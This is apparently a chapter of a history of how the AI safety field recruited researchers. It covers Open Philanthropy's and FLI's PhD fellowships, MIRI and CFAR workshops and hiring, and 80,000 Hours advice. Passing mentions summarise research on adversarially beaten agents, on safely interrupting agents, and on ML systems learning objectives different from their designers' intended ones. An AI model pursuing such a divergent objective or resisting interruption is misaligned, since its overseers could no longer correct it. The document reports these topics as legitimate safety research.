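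Established researchers could attend the centre's annual workshop, which grew from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019, and to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. Just over half of the 2020 attendees reported making significant changes to their work as a result. However, the centre chose participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones, and most already had a strong interest in reducing existential risk.

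### The limits of the academic route

Few professors were both willing and able to supervise this work. The centre had nine faculty investigators in 2020, but all six new PhD students who joined that autumn came to study with Russell or Dragan. Russell called six a record. Other universities had a few possible supervisors, such as David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse at Toronto, who attended the 2020 workshop. Funding alone could not quickly add more supervisors, because a new professor needs a doctorate and usually several years of research first.

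Doctorates are also slow. The 13 students in the table took about five and a half years on average, and only Sadigh and Fisac had finished by the end of 2019. If a funder expected powerful AI within 20 years, more than a quarter of that time would pass before most students who started in 2016 graduated. But PhD students do research while they train, which makes the delay less serious. Hadfield-Menell, for example, published his best-known papers years before he graduated.

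Students also had to publish papers that ML reviewers would accept. The centre encouraged this and sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences, because Russell wanted its ideas to become normal in mainstream AI instead of staying within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". He believed publishing there had helped make AI safety respectable. Students also needed those publications to get jobs.

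Some kinds of safety research met this standard more easily than others. Gleave and his colleagues showed that game-playing agents that seemed reliable could lose to opponents that behaved almost randomly. This was a striking failure in existing systems, and a leading ML conference accepted the paper. More abstract work could take longer to publish. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs able to inspect each other's code could reach a stable state of mutual trust, but they struggled to state this rigorously enough for peer review. Andrew Critch developed a proof at MIRI, but it passed review only after he had moved to Berkeley. A logic journal published it in 2019.

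In 2020, Critch and David Krueger released a preprint surveying how 29 areas of AI research bear on existential risk. The survey would have been hard to turn into a conference paper, and a doctoral student who spent a year on similar work might have ended the year without a publication.

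## The Open Philanthropy PhD fellowship

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley could supervise only a few students, but Open Philanthropy could reach students at other universities by paying them directly, whoever their supervisors were, through the fellowship Dewey had described in his 2017 talk. Dewey investigated the grants for the first four classes. Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows in May 2018 and eight more in May 2019, and did not require any of them to work on AI safety.

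### What the fellows received

According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses. Open Philanthropy also paid tuition and fees. Support lasted through the fifth year of the PhD, and fellows could ask to renew it after that. GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing for graduate students at Rutgers University, gives the same terms for the round that closed in October 2019. An average FLI project from 2015 had about $60,000 a year in total, so a fellow at an expensive university could cost more each year than such a project.

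Full-time PhD students in AI or ML could apply from any country and in any year of study, as could undergraduates about to start a PhD. Open Philanthropy did not require internships, limit where fellows could take them or claim rights to fellows' inventions. Fellows could move the money to another research group or university, or postpone it during an internship. Open Philanthropy also offered to try to support fellows who wanted to continue outside academia.

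The fellowship gave students some independence from their supervisors, because a supervisor has less power over a student who brings their own salary. But a fellow who wanted to write a thesis on alignment still needed a supervisor who would accept the topic.

Fellows were also free to choose their subject. Open Philanthropy announced each class under the title *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. In the first announcement, it said fellows had a "broad mandate" to think about which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, and then to do whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of progress in AI. They were not bound by the research plans in their applications and could change topics within AI and ML. Open Philanthropy also planned to hold gatherings once or twice a year, where fellows could get to know each other and meet other researchers with similar interests.

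### How Open Philanthropy chose them

Open Philanthropy used the same four criteria for both classes: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and a desire to focus on AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" in their research. Only the last has much to do with safety, and students could meet it even if they expected those impacts to be very good.

Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. In its last instructions for applicants, Open Philanthropy said that its own staff and several outside ML researchers would read the statements. Applicants could impress them either with a plan to work on a topic Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable or with careful reasoning about how their research related to the risks. Open Philanthropy thought students' motives and reasoning could be more revealing than their immediate plans.

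Judging applicants by their motives rather than their plans makes sense at the start of a career, when plans will probably change, but motives are harder to check. A student who had read Karnofsky's posts could write a persuasive page about transformative AI, win the fellowship and continue the same research without breaking any rule. The terms did remove one reason for students who already had the fellowship to describe ordinary ML research as safety research, because Open Philanthropy would support them either way.

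The fellowship accepted fewer than 4% of its more than 180 applicants in 2018 and fewer than 5% of its more than 175 applicants in 2019. It was harder to win than an FLI grant, which about one applicant in 18 received in 2018. Open Philanthropy could therefore demand very strong academic ability, and at least three fellows had already won or shared a best-paper award at a major ML conference.

The first class cost about $1,245,000 over five years and the second about $2,325,000. Both figures are estimates because future tuition fees and exchange rates were unknown. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists an earlier figure of $1,135,000 for the first class. Seven full five-year awards would have cost $1.75 million even without tuition, so several of the first fellows must have been partway through their doctorates. The first class included experienced researchers such as Chris Maddison,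 a research scientist at DeepMind and a founding member of the AlphaGo project, and Noam Brown, who had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top human players at no-limit poker.

### What the fellows worked on

Open Philanthropy published a short profile of each fellow. The table sorts the topics in these profiles into three groups. "Safety" means work on getting AI systems to do what people want or otherwise preventing serious unintended harm. "Reliability" means work on making current systems robust, predictable or explainable. "Other ML" is everything else.

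| Class | Fellow | Research topic at selection | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan, Stanford | Provably reliable and fair ML, especially against adversaries | Reliability |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison, Oxford | Methods of inference and optimisation for large, flexible models | Other ML |
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp, ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings | Reliability |
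| 2018 | Jon Gauthier, MIT | Models of how people learn and understand language | Other ML |
| 2018 | Michael Janner, Berkeley | Machines that solve problems as flexibly as people | Other ML |
| 2018 | Noam Brown, Carnegie Mellon | Strategic reasoning when players have incomplete information | Other ML |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong, Oxford | Understanding and explaining the inside of neural networks | Reliability |
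| 2019 | Aidan Gomez, Oxford | Scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters | Other ML |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas, MIT | Robust learning systems and the principles behind modern ML | Reliability |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo, MIT | Provable robustness, privacy and fairness | Reliability |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu, Berkeley | Theory of reliable ML with good long-term effects on society | Reliability |
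| 2019 | Max Simchowitz, Berkeley | Learning from data that change over time or in response to the learner | Other ML |
| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri, Stanford | Conceptual reasoning in ML models, and interpretability | Reliability |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti, Stanford | Language understanding for agents that work with people | Other ML |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli, Berkeley | Learning what people want despite their irrational behaviour | Safety |

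On this count, one fellow worked on safety, seven on reliability and seven on other ML. Two more could arguably count as safety researchers, which would raise the total to three. Berkenkamp wanted theoretical guarantees of safety for learning robots, which is close to the problem of safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Karamcheti wanted his agents to act safely in different environments, though his main subject was language. A short profile can also leave out a student's reasons for choosing a topic. But Milli, the one clear case, had worked on alignment with Russell since she was an undergraduate, so the fellowship didn't bring her into the field.

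Open Philanthropy would probably have counted more of the fellows' work as alignment research. The sample topics it gave for such research fell into three main categories: reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Milli's topic belongs to the first, and all seven fellows in the reliability group worked on something close to the second or third.

Open Philanthropy included these subjects because failures in unfamiliar situations become more dangerous as a system gains influence, and could be especially harmful if they caused the system to learn the wrong objective. Interpretability could help people catch this error. If researchers can inspect a system's learned model of what people want, they may be able to tell whether it will lead to good behaviour.

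Research on hostile inputs might help in a similar way. An adversarial example, such as Dewey's panda, shows that a classifier has learned a different concept from the one its designers intended. An advanced system with a slightly wrong concept of harm could do a lot of harm. But Open Philanthropy warned that not all work on its sample topics would be relevant to alignment, and the fellows' profiles are too short to show whose work was.

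### The case for a broad mandate

Open Philanthropy believed that researchers could already do useful work to improve the outcome of transformative AI, and that supporting talented young researchers was among the best ways to contribute. But it was unsure which approaches would work, and said it expected fellows to find many promising directions that weren't on its list. If so, a strict list of topics might have excluded the best ideas.

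Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community with a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". A student who wonders about catastrophic risk may be the only one in their laboratory, and funding that student alone would not change this. Having fourteen other fellows to talk to, some of them already well known, would make the subject seem less eccentric. The fellowship could have made safety more respectable even if most fellows never worked on it. This respectability would mean less, though, because the terms were so loose that a student could accept the money without endorsing anything.

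Open Philanthropy was betting that some excellent researchers, left to decide for themselves, would find the arguments about risk convincing and change direction. But fellows still had to impress conference reviewers and future employers, most of whom had no special interest in catastrophic risk. One or two gatherings a year may not have been enough to counteract those incentives.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, which worried about advanced AI, was supporting some research that could make AI more powerful. Gomez wanted much larger neural networks that could handle hundreds of tasks, and Janner wanted machines with humanlike flexibility. But it is plausible that such strong students would have found money elsewhere and done the same research, since Open Philanthropy explicitly welcomed applicants who already had funding. Bergal (2021) repeated this invitation in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, when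 she advertised the last round to a mailing list for women in ML, and suggested that the programme's mission and community might appeal to applicants.

But this reply also weakens the case for the fellowship. If the money made no difference to what Gomez or Janner studied, it probably made little difference to the other fellows' research either. Any effect would then have had to come from the community, or from the time students spent thinking about risk because they wanted to apply. The time spent thinking about risk could also have influenced the hundreds of applicants who did not win.

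### Two scholarships for people already concerned

In 2018, Open Philanthropy also tried a more targeted approach, recommending about $159,000 over two years to cover two AI researchers' tuition, fees, living expenses and travel during their degrees. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, described this as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". In effective altruism, "value-aligned" usually means sharing the movement's aims, which here presumably included reducing the risks of advanced AI.

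Dewey also investigated these grants, so he was trying both approaches in the same year. For the fellowship, he looked for outstanding ML students with some interest in AI's long-term effects and hoped they would come to work on safety. For the scholarships, he looked for people who already shared the goal and were good enough to pursue it.

Open Philanthropy seems to have given the fellowship priority over the scholarships, which it classed as discretionary support and which cost about an eighth as much as the first class of fellows. But a scholarship is easier to justify if the recipient could not otherwise have afforded the degree, because it may then add a safety researcher to the field. Open Philanthropy did not name the two recipients or describe their other options, so readers cannot tell whether this was true of them.

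### Were the fellows safety researchers?

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum made the difference between the two approaches explicit. One contributor argued that funders already supported several select groups of early-career AI safety researchers, including Open Philanthropy's fellows. The contributor believed that safety-minded PhD students around the world were not much weaker on average, so funders should offer them scholarships too.

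Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme and investigated the 2020 fellowship grants with Dewey, replied that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She also doubted that the wider pool was nearly as strong, and said the contributor needed much more evidence to claim that it was. The contributor answered that if Open Philanthropy did not expect fellows to do safety research, the justification for funding them must be quite different, and left the fellows out of the comparison.

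Olsson's description fits the table, in which only one of the fifteen topics is clearly about safety. She said she was not giving Open Philanthropy's full case for the fellowship, and she may have put "AI safety" in quotation marks because she was using the term narrowly. Her description is also compatible with the published criteria, because a student can be interested in making AI's long-term effects a central focus without having done so yet.

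But if she was right, counting the fifteen fellows as new safety researchers in 2018 and 2019 exaggerates the field's growth. One also can't judge the programme by whether fellows kept their promises, because they hadn't promised to work on safety and could have met every condition while spending five years on poker.

A better test is whether the fellows moved towards safety during or after their PhDs more often than similar students without the fellowship. With more than 20 applicants for each place, many strong candidates must have narrowly missed out. Comparing their later research with that of the fellows would give a reasonable estimate of the fellowship's effect. The estimate could still be too high, because Open Philanthropy may have chosen the applicants it thought most likely to move towards safety anyway.

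Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published such a comparison. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky wrote that the organization's work on evaluating its own impact was at an early stage. By then, only the criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare teams had produced internal reviews of their grants. He hoped to have a much better idea of the impact of at least one or two sets of grants by 2020, but did not say whether AI would be one of them.

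### The later classes

The number of applicants to the fellowship more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, although Open Philanthropy increased the number of places only slightly. The last column of the table sorts topics in the same rough way as before.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Approximate cost | Fellows with a safety topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Below 3% | $2,300,000 | 2 or 3 |
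| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | About 1% | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | Not stated | $1,840,000 | 8 |

The uncertainty about 2020 concerns Ethan Perez of New York University. He wanted to develop learning methods that could eventually answer questions people can't answer themselves. This is close to scalable oversight, since people can't easily check such answers, but Open Philanthropy did not mention safety in his profile. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reported four fellows but published five profiles. Good Ventures counted five, costing $1.3 million. Perhaps one fellow later gave up the award.

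Eight of the eleven profiles that Open Philanthropy published of its 2022 fellows are about alignment or closely related problems, compared with one of the first fifteen. At least five of the eleven had studied, interned or done research at CHAI. One of them, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of his PhD. The 2022 fellows were much more likely to work on safety, but Open Philanthropy had less chance of changing their plans.

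Part of the reason may be that Open Philanthropy changed its criteria. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) told students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that the fellowship was open to people interested in any AI research topic. In its last description of the programme, Open Philanthropy instead asked for an interest in research that would make advanced AI less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Yet the announcement of the 2022 class still listed the old criteria. More students also wanted to work on alignment by then, so Open Philanthropy might have chosen a similar class under the old wording.

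The 2022 class was the last. Open Philanthropy lists no later one among its grants and describes the fellowship as "on pause until further notice", without giving a reason. Students had other sources of money by this time, including Open Philanthropy's own early-career programme, which could pay for graduate study. Open Philanthropy automatically considered fellowship applicants for that programme too, so it may have decided that it no longer needed both, but this is a guess.

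### FLI's stricter fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had started a similar fellowship, named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI and Open Philanthropy each paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes almost the same package: five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research expenses and, in the US, the UK and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. FLI also refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

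The main difference is that FLI's fellows must work on existential safety. FLI's fellowship is for new students who plan to do so, and for existing students who would otherwise have no funding for it. The second condition is meant to ensure that the money supports work that would not otherwise happen. Open Philanthropy did not ensure this, since it also invited students who had other funding.

Under FLI's definition of the subject, interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in new situations. Applicants working on topics such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI more competent need a coherent plan for applying the work to existential risk. FLI's examples of research that needs such a plan include creating agents that pursue objectives in partially observable environments. Brown's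 poker program, which had to play without seeing its opponents' cards, fits this description almost exactly.

These rules make it much harder for a student to win the fellowship by relabelling ordinary ML research as safety work. They also exclude many of the people Open Philanthropy originally wanted, such as talented students who find the arguments about AI risk interesting but aren't yet ready to write a thesis on them.

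FLI also requires fellows to agree to donate half their gross pay to a charity, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if within two years of finishing they join a company that is racing to build AGI and does not push for strong binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. FLI believes such a move is bad for humanity, even if the fellow joins a safety team. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, put no limits on where its fellows could intern, and when it made its grant to OpenAI, it hoped to improve the career options of safety researchers there.

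The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists fifteen fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. According to its *Fellowships*, FLI is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction, and it has not set a date for a decision.

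## Workshops and hiring at MIRI and CFAR

MIRI and CFAR, an organisation that taught workshops on reasoning, brought people to California for a few days or weeks, whereas the PhD fellowships supported students at their own universities for years. Their early programmes were mostly for mathematicians and for researchers who already cared about AI safety. From 2018 they focused on programmers, because MIRI wanted to hire some. CFAR ran only one workshop for people in ML, in 2016.

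### The summer fellows programmes

CFAR ran the first summer fellows programme for MIRI in July 2015. It lasted three weeks and was meant to make participants better at technical research on aligning a superintelligent AI. Places were free, and CFAR offered people in exceptional financial need help with travel. Applicants needed an aptitude for mathematics but no formal qualifications. CFAR expected participants to arrive with very different skills and to teach each other.

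CFAR had the idea for the programme so late that many people had already planned their summers. It advertised before it knew whether it could find the 14 good participants it wanted, and confirmed the programme once enough people had applied. The organisers went ahead partly because attitudes had changed, and one of them said that nobody could have planned such a programme a year earlier. By 2015 more people with strong mathematical skills were interested in AI risk, and CFAR could address the subject with less danger of putting off the wider audience for its ordinary workshops. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and FLI's open letter had both come out within the previous year or so, and may well have helped.

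Demand later grew quickly. MIRI (2018) reported 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the acceptance rate fell from 40% to less than 20%. The 2018 programme lasted two and a half weeks and was more mathematical than the one before. It ended with a burst of blogging, in which one participant argued that an agent that learns from human behaviour can't learn values that people haven't yet learned themselves. MIRI thought the 2018 fellows got further into alignment problems than those in earlier years and started more lasting collaborations with each other and with its staff.

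These were good results for MIRI's kind of theory, but they are weak evidence about ML recruiting. A student who enjoyed three weeks of logic and decision theory was a more natural recruit for MIRI than for DeepMind or OpenAI.

### The colloquium and the ML workshop of 2016

In 2016 MIRI and FHI held a 22-day colloquium at MIRI's office for AI scientists who were already concerned about safety. According to FHI, more than 50 people came from 25 institutions, though about 15 were there on an average day. The programme had 17 talks and four weekend workshops. The workshops covered how to make AI systems transparent, make them tolerate errors, specify what people want, and model situations with several agents.

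Russell gave the opening talk, and other speakers included Dietterich, Bart Selman of Cornell and Francesca Rossi, all established academics who did not need MIRI's approval. Alan Fern, a colleague of Dietterich's, presented their FLI-funded research on unknown unknowns. Some visitors also worked together between talks. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt led a group that studied the theory of the game between a person and a robot that Hadfield-Menell and Russell had described. Others built test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning agents, to study questions such as whether people can safely interrupt an agent. Amodei, Olah and Christiano contributed ideas for the environments.

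Most of the people named in FHI's report were already working on AI safety, so the colloquium was more useful for starting collaborations than for recruiting. Attendees said it needed more structure, and FHI planned to make any similar event shorter and more focused. The low daily attendance supports making it shorter, since few professors can spend 22 days at one meeting.

In September that year, CFAR ran an experimental workshop that was closer to an attempt to win researchers over. "CFAR for ML", run with money from an FLI grant, combined most of CFAR's standard reasoning course with an extra day of discussion about alignment. About 23 people took part. A single day left little time to persuade sceptics, and one participant recalled leaving confused.

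Other groups also organised events. Volunteers ran the AI Safety Camp, and MIRI staff spoke in 2018 at the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague. That year a MIRI researcher and an intern also led an AI safety retreat for MIT students and alumni.

### Why MIRI wanted programmers

Until 2017 MIRI had looked mainly for mathematicians who could do original research with little supervision, and such people are rare. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It had decided to try out some new ideas by building software, and a good engineer could help with an experiment without inventing a research programme. MIRI looked for programming ability and "value alignment", and was generally willing to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed.

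In 2017 MIRI still said it particularly wanted engineers with ML experience. The following year its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote that applicants should be about as capable as a very good programmer at Google, but didn't need a PhD, a background in ML or research experience.

Soares thought that AGI built on principles similar to those of deep learning would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on making such systems robust. Deep learning systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network a little at a time to reduce its errors, and the resulting network may work very well without anyone understanding how. MIRI was therefore looking for a new foundation for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programs resemble mathematical functions, and drew on type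 theory, a branch of logic. Years of experience training neural networks would have been no great advantage in this work.

Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. When he was 10 he couldn't reason sensibly about infinity, but by 20 he could, because he had learned better concepts from mathematicians. He thought even careful researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a goal, and that they needed better concepts before anyone built one.

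This conflicts with Karnofsky and Dewey's argument for recruiting people who could build learning systems. Soares agreed that such systems might cause a catastrophe, and wrote that the speed of progress in ML alarmed many at MIRI. But he doubted that making existing systems more robust would help researchers learn how to align their successors. If he was right, a gifted Haskell programmer could be a better recruit than an ML professor.

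Soares said that MIRI wasn't trying to match ML in computing efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. This was a weakness in MIRI's plan, because companies are unlikely to give up methods that work for safer ones that are slower and harder to use. He answered that MIRI mainly wanted to give future developers a clearer view of the problem, which might help them whatever methods they used. That is possible, but the benefit depended on MIRI finishing its work in time and then persuading those developers to listen.

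### Private research and its cost for recruiting

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and explained that MIRI could not tell in advance whether its ideas would turn out more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each result, so users know how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, whereas probability theory was central to the discovery of modern ML.

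Soares had other reasons. Researchers who worried about the consequences of publishing had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and he saw little sign that it had helped them so far.

When Soares explained the purpose of MIRI's research, he wrote, "We really genuinely don't mean outreach." He had the impression that most research motivated by the dangers of AGI was at least partly an attempt to influence or enlarge the field, so he thought MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the central problems. He also believed that new concepts often come from small groups and spread quickly once they are clear. Amodei and his co-authors, by contrast, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly to recruit.

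Soares foresaw that keeping research private would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers. A good programmer thinking of leaving a well-paid job could not read most of MIRI's work, and MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with outsiders and find out who was good. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks and promised to work hard to offset some of the harm to recruiting. He suggested several ways for interested people to get to know MIRI, including a residential workshop. Over several days in the same house, both sides could learn some of what they would otherwise have learned from a joint project.

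The workshops are hard to reconcile with Soares's statement that MIRI was not focusing on field-building of any kind. MIRI counted them among its efforts to increase the amount of alignment research in the world. Buck Shlegeris, the engineer who handled admissions, said in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he divided his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. His recruitment and outreach in 2019 included a road trip along the East Coast to meet readers of the blog Slate Star Codex and local effective altruism groups. Soares probably meant that MIRI did not choose its research topics to win people over, though it clearly wanted to do so by other means.

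### Four days in Bodega Bay

MIRI and CFAR began a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists in February 2018. They held eight workshops that year and eight the next, each lasting four or four and a half days, with roughly 15 to 20 participants. Soares said that Shlegeris admitted only people he judged to be "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", but that the workshops had a wider purpose than hiring. According to MIRI's page for applicants, the organisers drew largely on communities whose style of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who use languages like Haskell. Some participants were mathematicians, and the organisers invited at least one person with a PhD in economics.

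Participants paid nothing, as MIRI and CFAR covered food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. Everyone met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and travelled together for two hours to a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Most people shared rooms.

A day consisted of talks, classes, discussions and walks, with frequent breaks, and games or a night hike in the evening. At one workshop, sessions lasted about 70 minutes, and the staff taught each one several times, to a quarter, a third or half of the participants. They kept changing the groups so that everyone met. The smaller groups left room for real discussion, though instructors often ran out of time to help each person with the exercises.

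Much of the teaching was about reasoning. In an exercise called "double crux", two people who disagree look for an underlying claim that would change either person's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. Participants practised such techniques on a question about AI or a problem in their own lives. They also spent several sessions "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling. One participant objected that they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI.

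The sessions on AI also invited disagreement. In a talk about when advanced AI might arrive, Shlegeris compared how much computing brains do with how much machines can do. The comparison implied that existing supercomputers should already be able to simulate a person, and that their successors should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. Nobody had come close to either, and Shlegeris asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. The question was a useful forecasting exercise and let the staff see how people thought.

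Anna Salamon, the president of CFAR and a member of MIRI's board, asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it could bring AGI closer, or frighten some people so much that they could no longer do anything useful. Salamon took the danger of panic seriously. She usually avoided going into detail with people who had not shown they wanted to hear it, and thought it was healthier for people to take in a difficult subject at their own pace.

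The organisers were also learning. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to find out which explanations of AI risk worked on the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew. He had a reputation among functional programmers and didn't want to give them the wrong impression of MIRI.

### A job applicant at the workshop

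For people who had applied to MIRI, the workshop was also part of the job interview. One of them, a programmer from France who had done research in logic, later published an account of it. He had applied after seeing a post by Shlegeris in February 2019 that said every software engineer in effective altruism who could imagine working at MIRI should apply. He took an online quiz, had two one-hour interviews and did a 14-hour programming task. MIRI paid him more for two hours of the task than a French PhD student earned in a day. It also wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding.

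At Bodega Bay he had to choose a personal problem for the exercises, and his biggest problem was that he needed a job. The instructor helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. While circling, he felt he had to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. He still didn't know what MIRI's programmers did, but he didn't ask, because it seemed in bad taste to keep reminding the staff why he had come. He told them that the arguments about AI risk had not convinced him. A MIRI staff member replied that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to pursue his application further at that point.

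Shlegeris replied publicly to the account. He agreed that the workshop had settled the matter and that combining a workshop with an interview was awkward, and said he wished he knew how to do it better. He considered the applicant very intelligent and a good programmer, but even before the workshop he had guessed that the man knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away. He thought the invitation was a gamble worth taking. He believed he was unusually open with applicants and was fairly sure he had warned this one about the awkwardness. The applicant didn't remember a warning, and said it would have helped to hear about Shlegeris's guess beforehand.

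Salamon said that CFAR ran the workshops jointly with MIRI and that hiring was only part of their purpose. Some people went straight to a job at MIRI, while others came back several times over months or years as they learned about the field. Some joined other safety organisations, and some realised that the work wasn't for them. She considered all of these good outcomes. She also said that the organisers kept making small changes in response to complaints, but that this was slow.

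This was one man's experience, and he admitted that the rejection had probably affected how he wrote about it. He also accepted that he had misremembered some of the conversations, and said he had appreciated the workshop overall. Another commenter thought most people at such events found it easier to put hiring out of their minds. But Shlegeris confirmed the central facts, and the difficulty he and the applicant described would be hard to remove. Sceptics learn most about AI risk when they feel free to argue, and wanting a job gives them a reason to keep quiet. MIRI's privacy made this worse for the applicant, because he couldn't learn from its published work what he would be doing.

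### How many people MIRI hired

By MIRI's count, the eight workshops in 2018 led to one full-time hire and four internships, and about ten more participants had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others joined different safety organisations. If each workshop had 15 participants, fewer than one place in a hundred had led to a full-time job at MIRI by the time of the count. The full-time hire was presumably Ben Weinstein-Raun, a former software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, who had attended a workshop earlier that year.

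MIRI also used internships to assess potential hires. It took nine research interns in 2018 for an average of two and a half months, at a total cost of about $170,000. It raised their pay to compete for engineers who had other offers. By the time it reviewed the year, it was interested in hiring three of the nine and had made formal offers to two.

Evan Hubinger, a former intern, joined MIRI's staff in 2019. He had written *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with a MIRI researcher and three outside collaborators. The paper is about ML systems that develop their own objective during training, which may differ from the one their designers intended. MIRI was extremely happy with the discussion and research that followed elsewhere. Its private research could not have had this effect, and the paper was also much closer to ML researchers' concerns than most of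 what MIRI published.

By December 2019, MIRI (2019) had added eight research staff towards its target of ten, and expected a ninth in February 2020. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI said its hires and the people it gave job trials typically came from the workshops. The workshops may not have found them all, because MIRI also sent people there who had already applied, including the programmer from France. Some of the recruits already had experience in ML. Jeremy Schlatter had worked on OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, and Seraphina Nix, the ninth recruit, had done research on deep reinforcement learning.

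Eight or nine out of ten is close to the target, but MIRI had hoped to hire engineers faster. In November 2018 Shlegeris said that he would have liked to hire dozens and expected about ten over the next year. A year later he put the number at around five. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in ability led to large differences in output. The advanced Haskell features MIRI used helped programmers who understood them and slowed down those who didn't. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide themselves what to work on, which required a good understanding of the whole project. And MIRI increasingly gave people an internship or a trial before a permanent job, which delayed hiring.

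These reasons undermine MIRI's 2017 plan. MIRI had expected engineers to be easier to find than independent researchers, but it needed engineers who could work independently too. Shlegeris thought it plausible that with more managers MIRI could have hired people who were excellent in many ways but lacked some of these qualities. The workshops brought in candidates, but they could do little about this problem because MIRI's hiring was partly limited by its ability to manage them.

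### Why the workshops stopped

MIRI planned ten workshops for 2020 but held the last of them early in the year, before the Covid-19 pandemic. For almost two years CFAR did little work with the public. Salamon explained in October 2021 that the workshops had not resumed once vaccines were available mainly because MIRI had ended the research programmes for which it needed staff. MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them in order to recruit for those programmes. At the end of 2019 Soares had reported that progress was slower than he had expected, although he was still optimistic.

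CFAR had come to depend on recruiting for MIRI. A former member of its staff recalled that between 2015 and 2018 most of its work was unrelated to finding people for MIRI. It ran the summer fellows programme for that purpose and otherwise looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. Over the next two years, the workshops for computer scientists became one of its two or three most important activities. When somebody estimated in 2021 that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI", Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. She was interested in running similar workshops with other groups that could contribute money or researchers. As of 2023, MIRI was not planning any more workshops.

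## Career advice and retraining grants

MIRI and CFAR could teach about 20 people at a time in person. 80,000 Hours, the career advice nonprofit, could reach far more through its website and podcast. Much of its advice was about retraining, but readers had to do this on their own and usually paid for it themselves.

### What 80,000 Hours offered

80,000 Hours published material for each stage of deciding on a career in AI safety. In his 2017 profile of the problem, Wiblin explained why AI risk might deserve a career. Readers who agreed could use a reading list, the "AI safety syllabus", which is dated August 2016 in *AI safety technical research*, an archive of 80,000 Hours articles. By July 2017 the organisation had also published a review of the ML PhD as a career step.

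Students can roughly judge from their grades and what their professors tell them whether they meet Wiblin's test of fit, the ability to complete a PhD at a top-20 programme. The test is less helpful to software engineers who left university years ago. Ryan Carey, a safety researcher at FHI who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, heard from many such engineers who wanted to help. According to *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), they typically wanted to quit their jobs and apply for engineering posts in AI safety, and asked him how.

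At the end of his interview with Amodei, Wiblin said that 80,000 Hours was coaching some people to help them get jobs at places like OpenAI. He invited listeners to apply for coaching if they were in a really good position to get such a job. He considered these jobs among the most valuable anyone could take.

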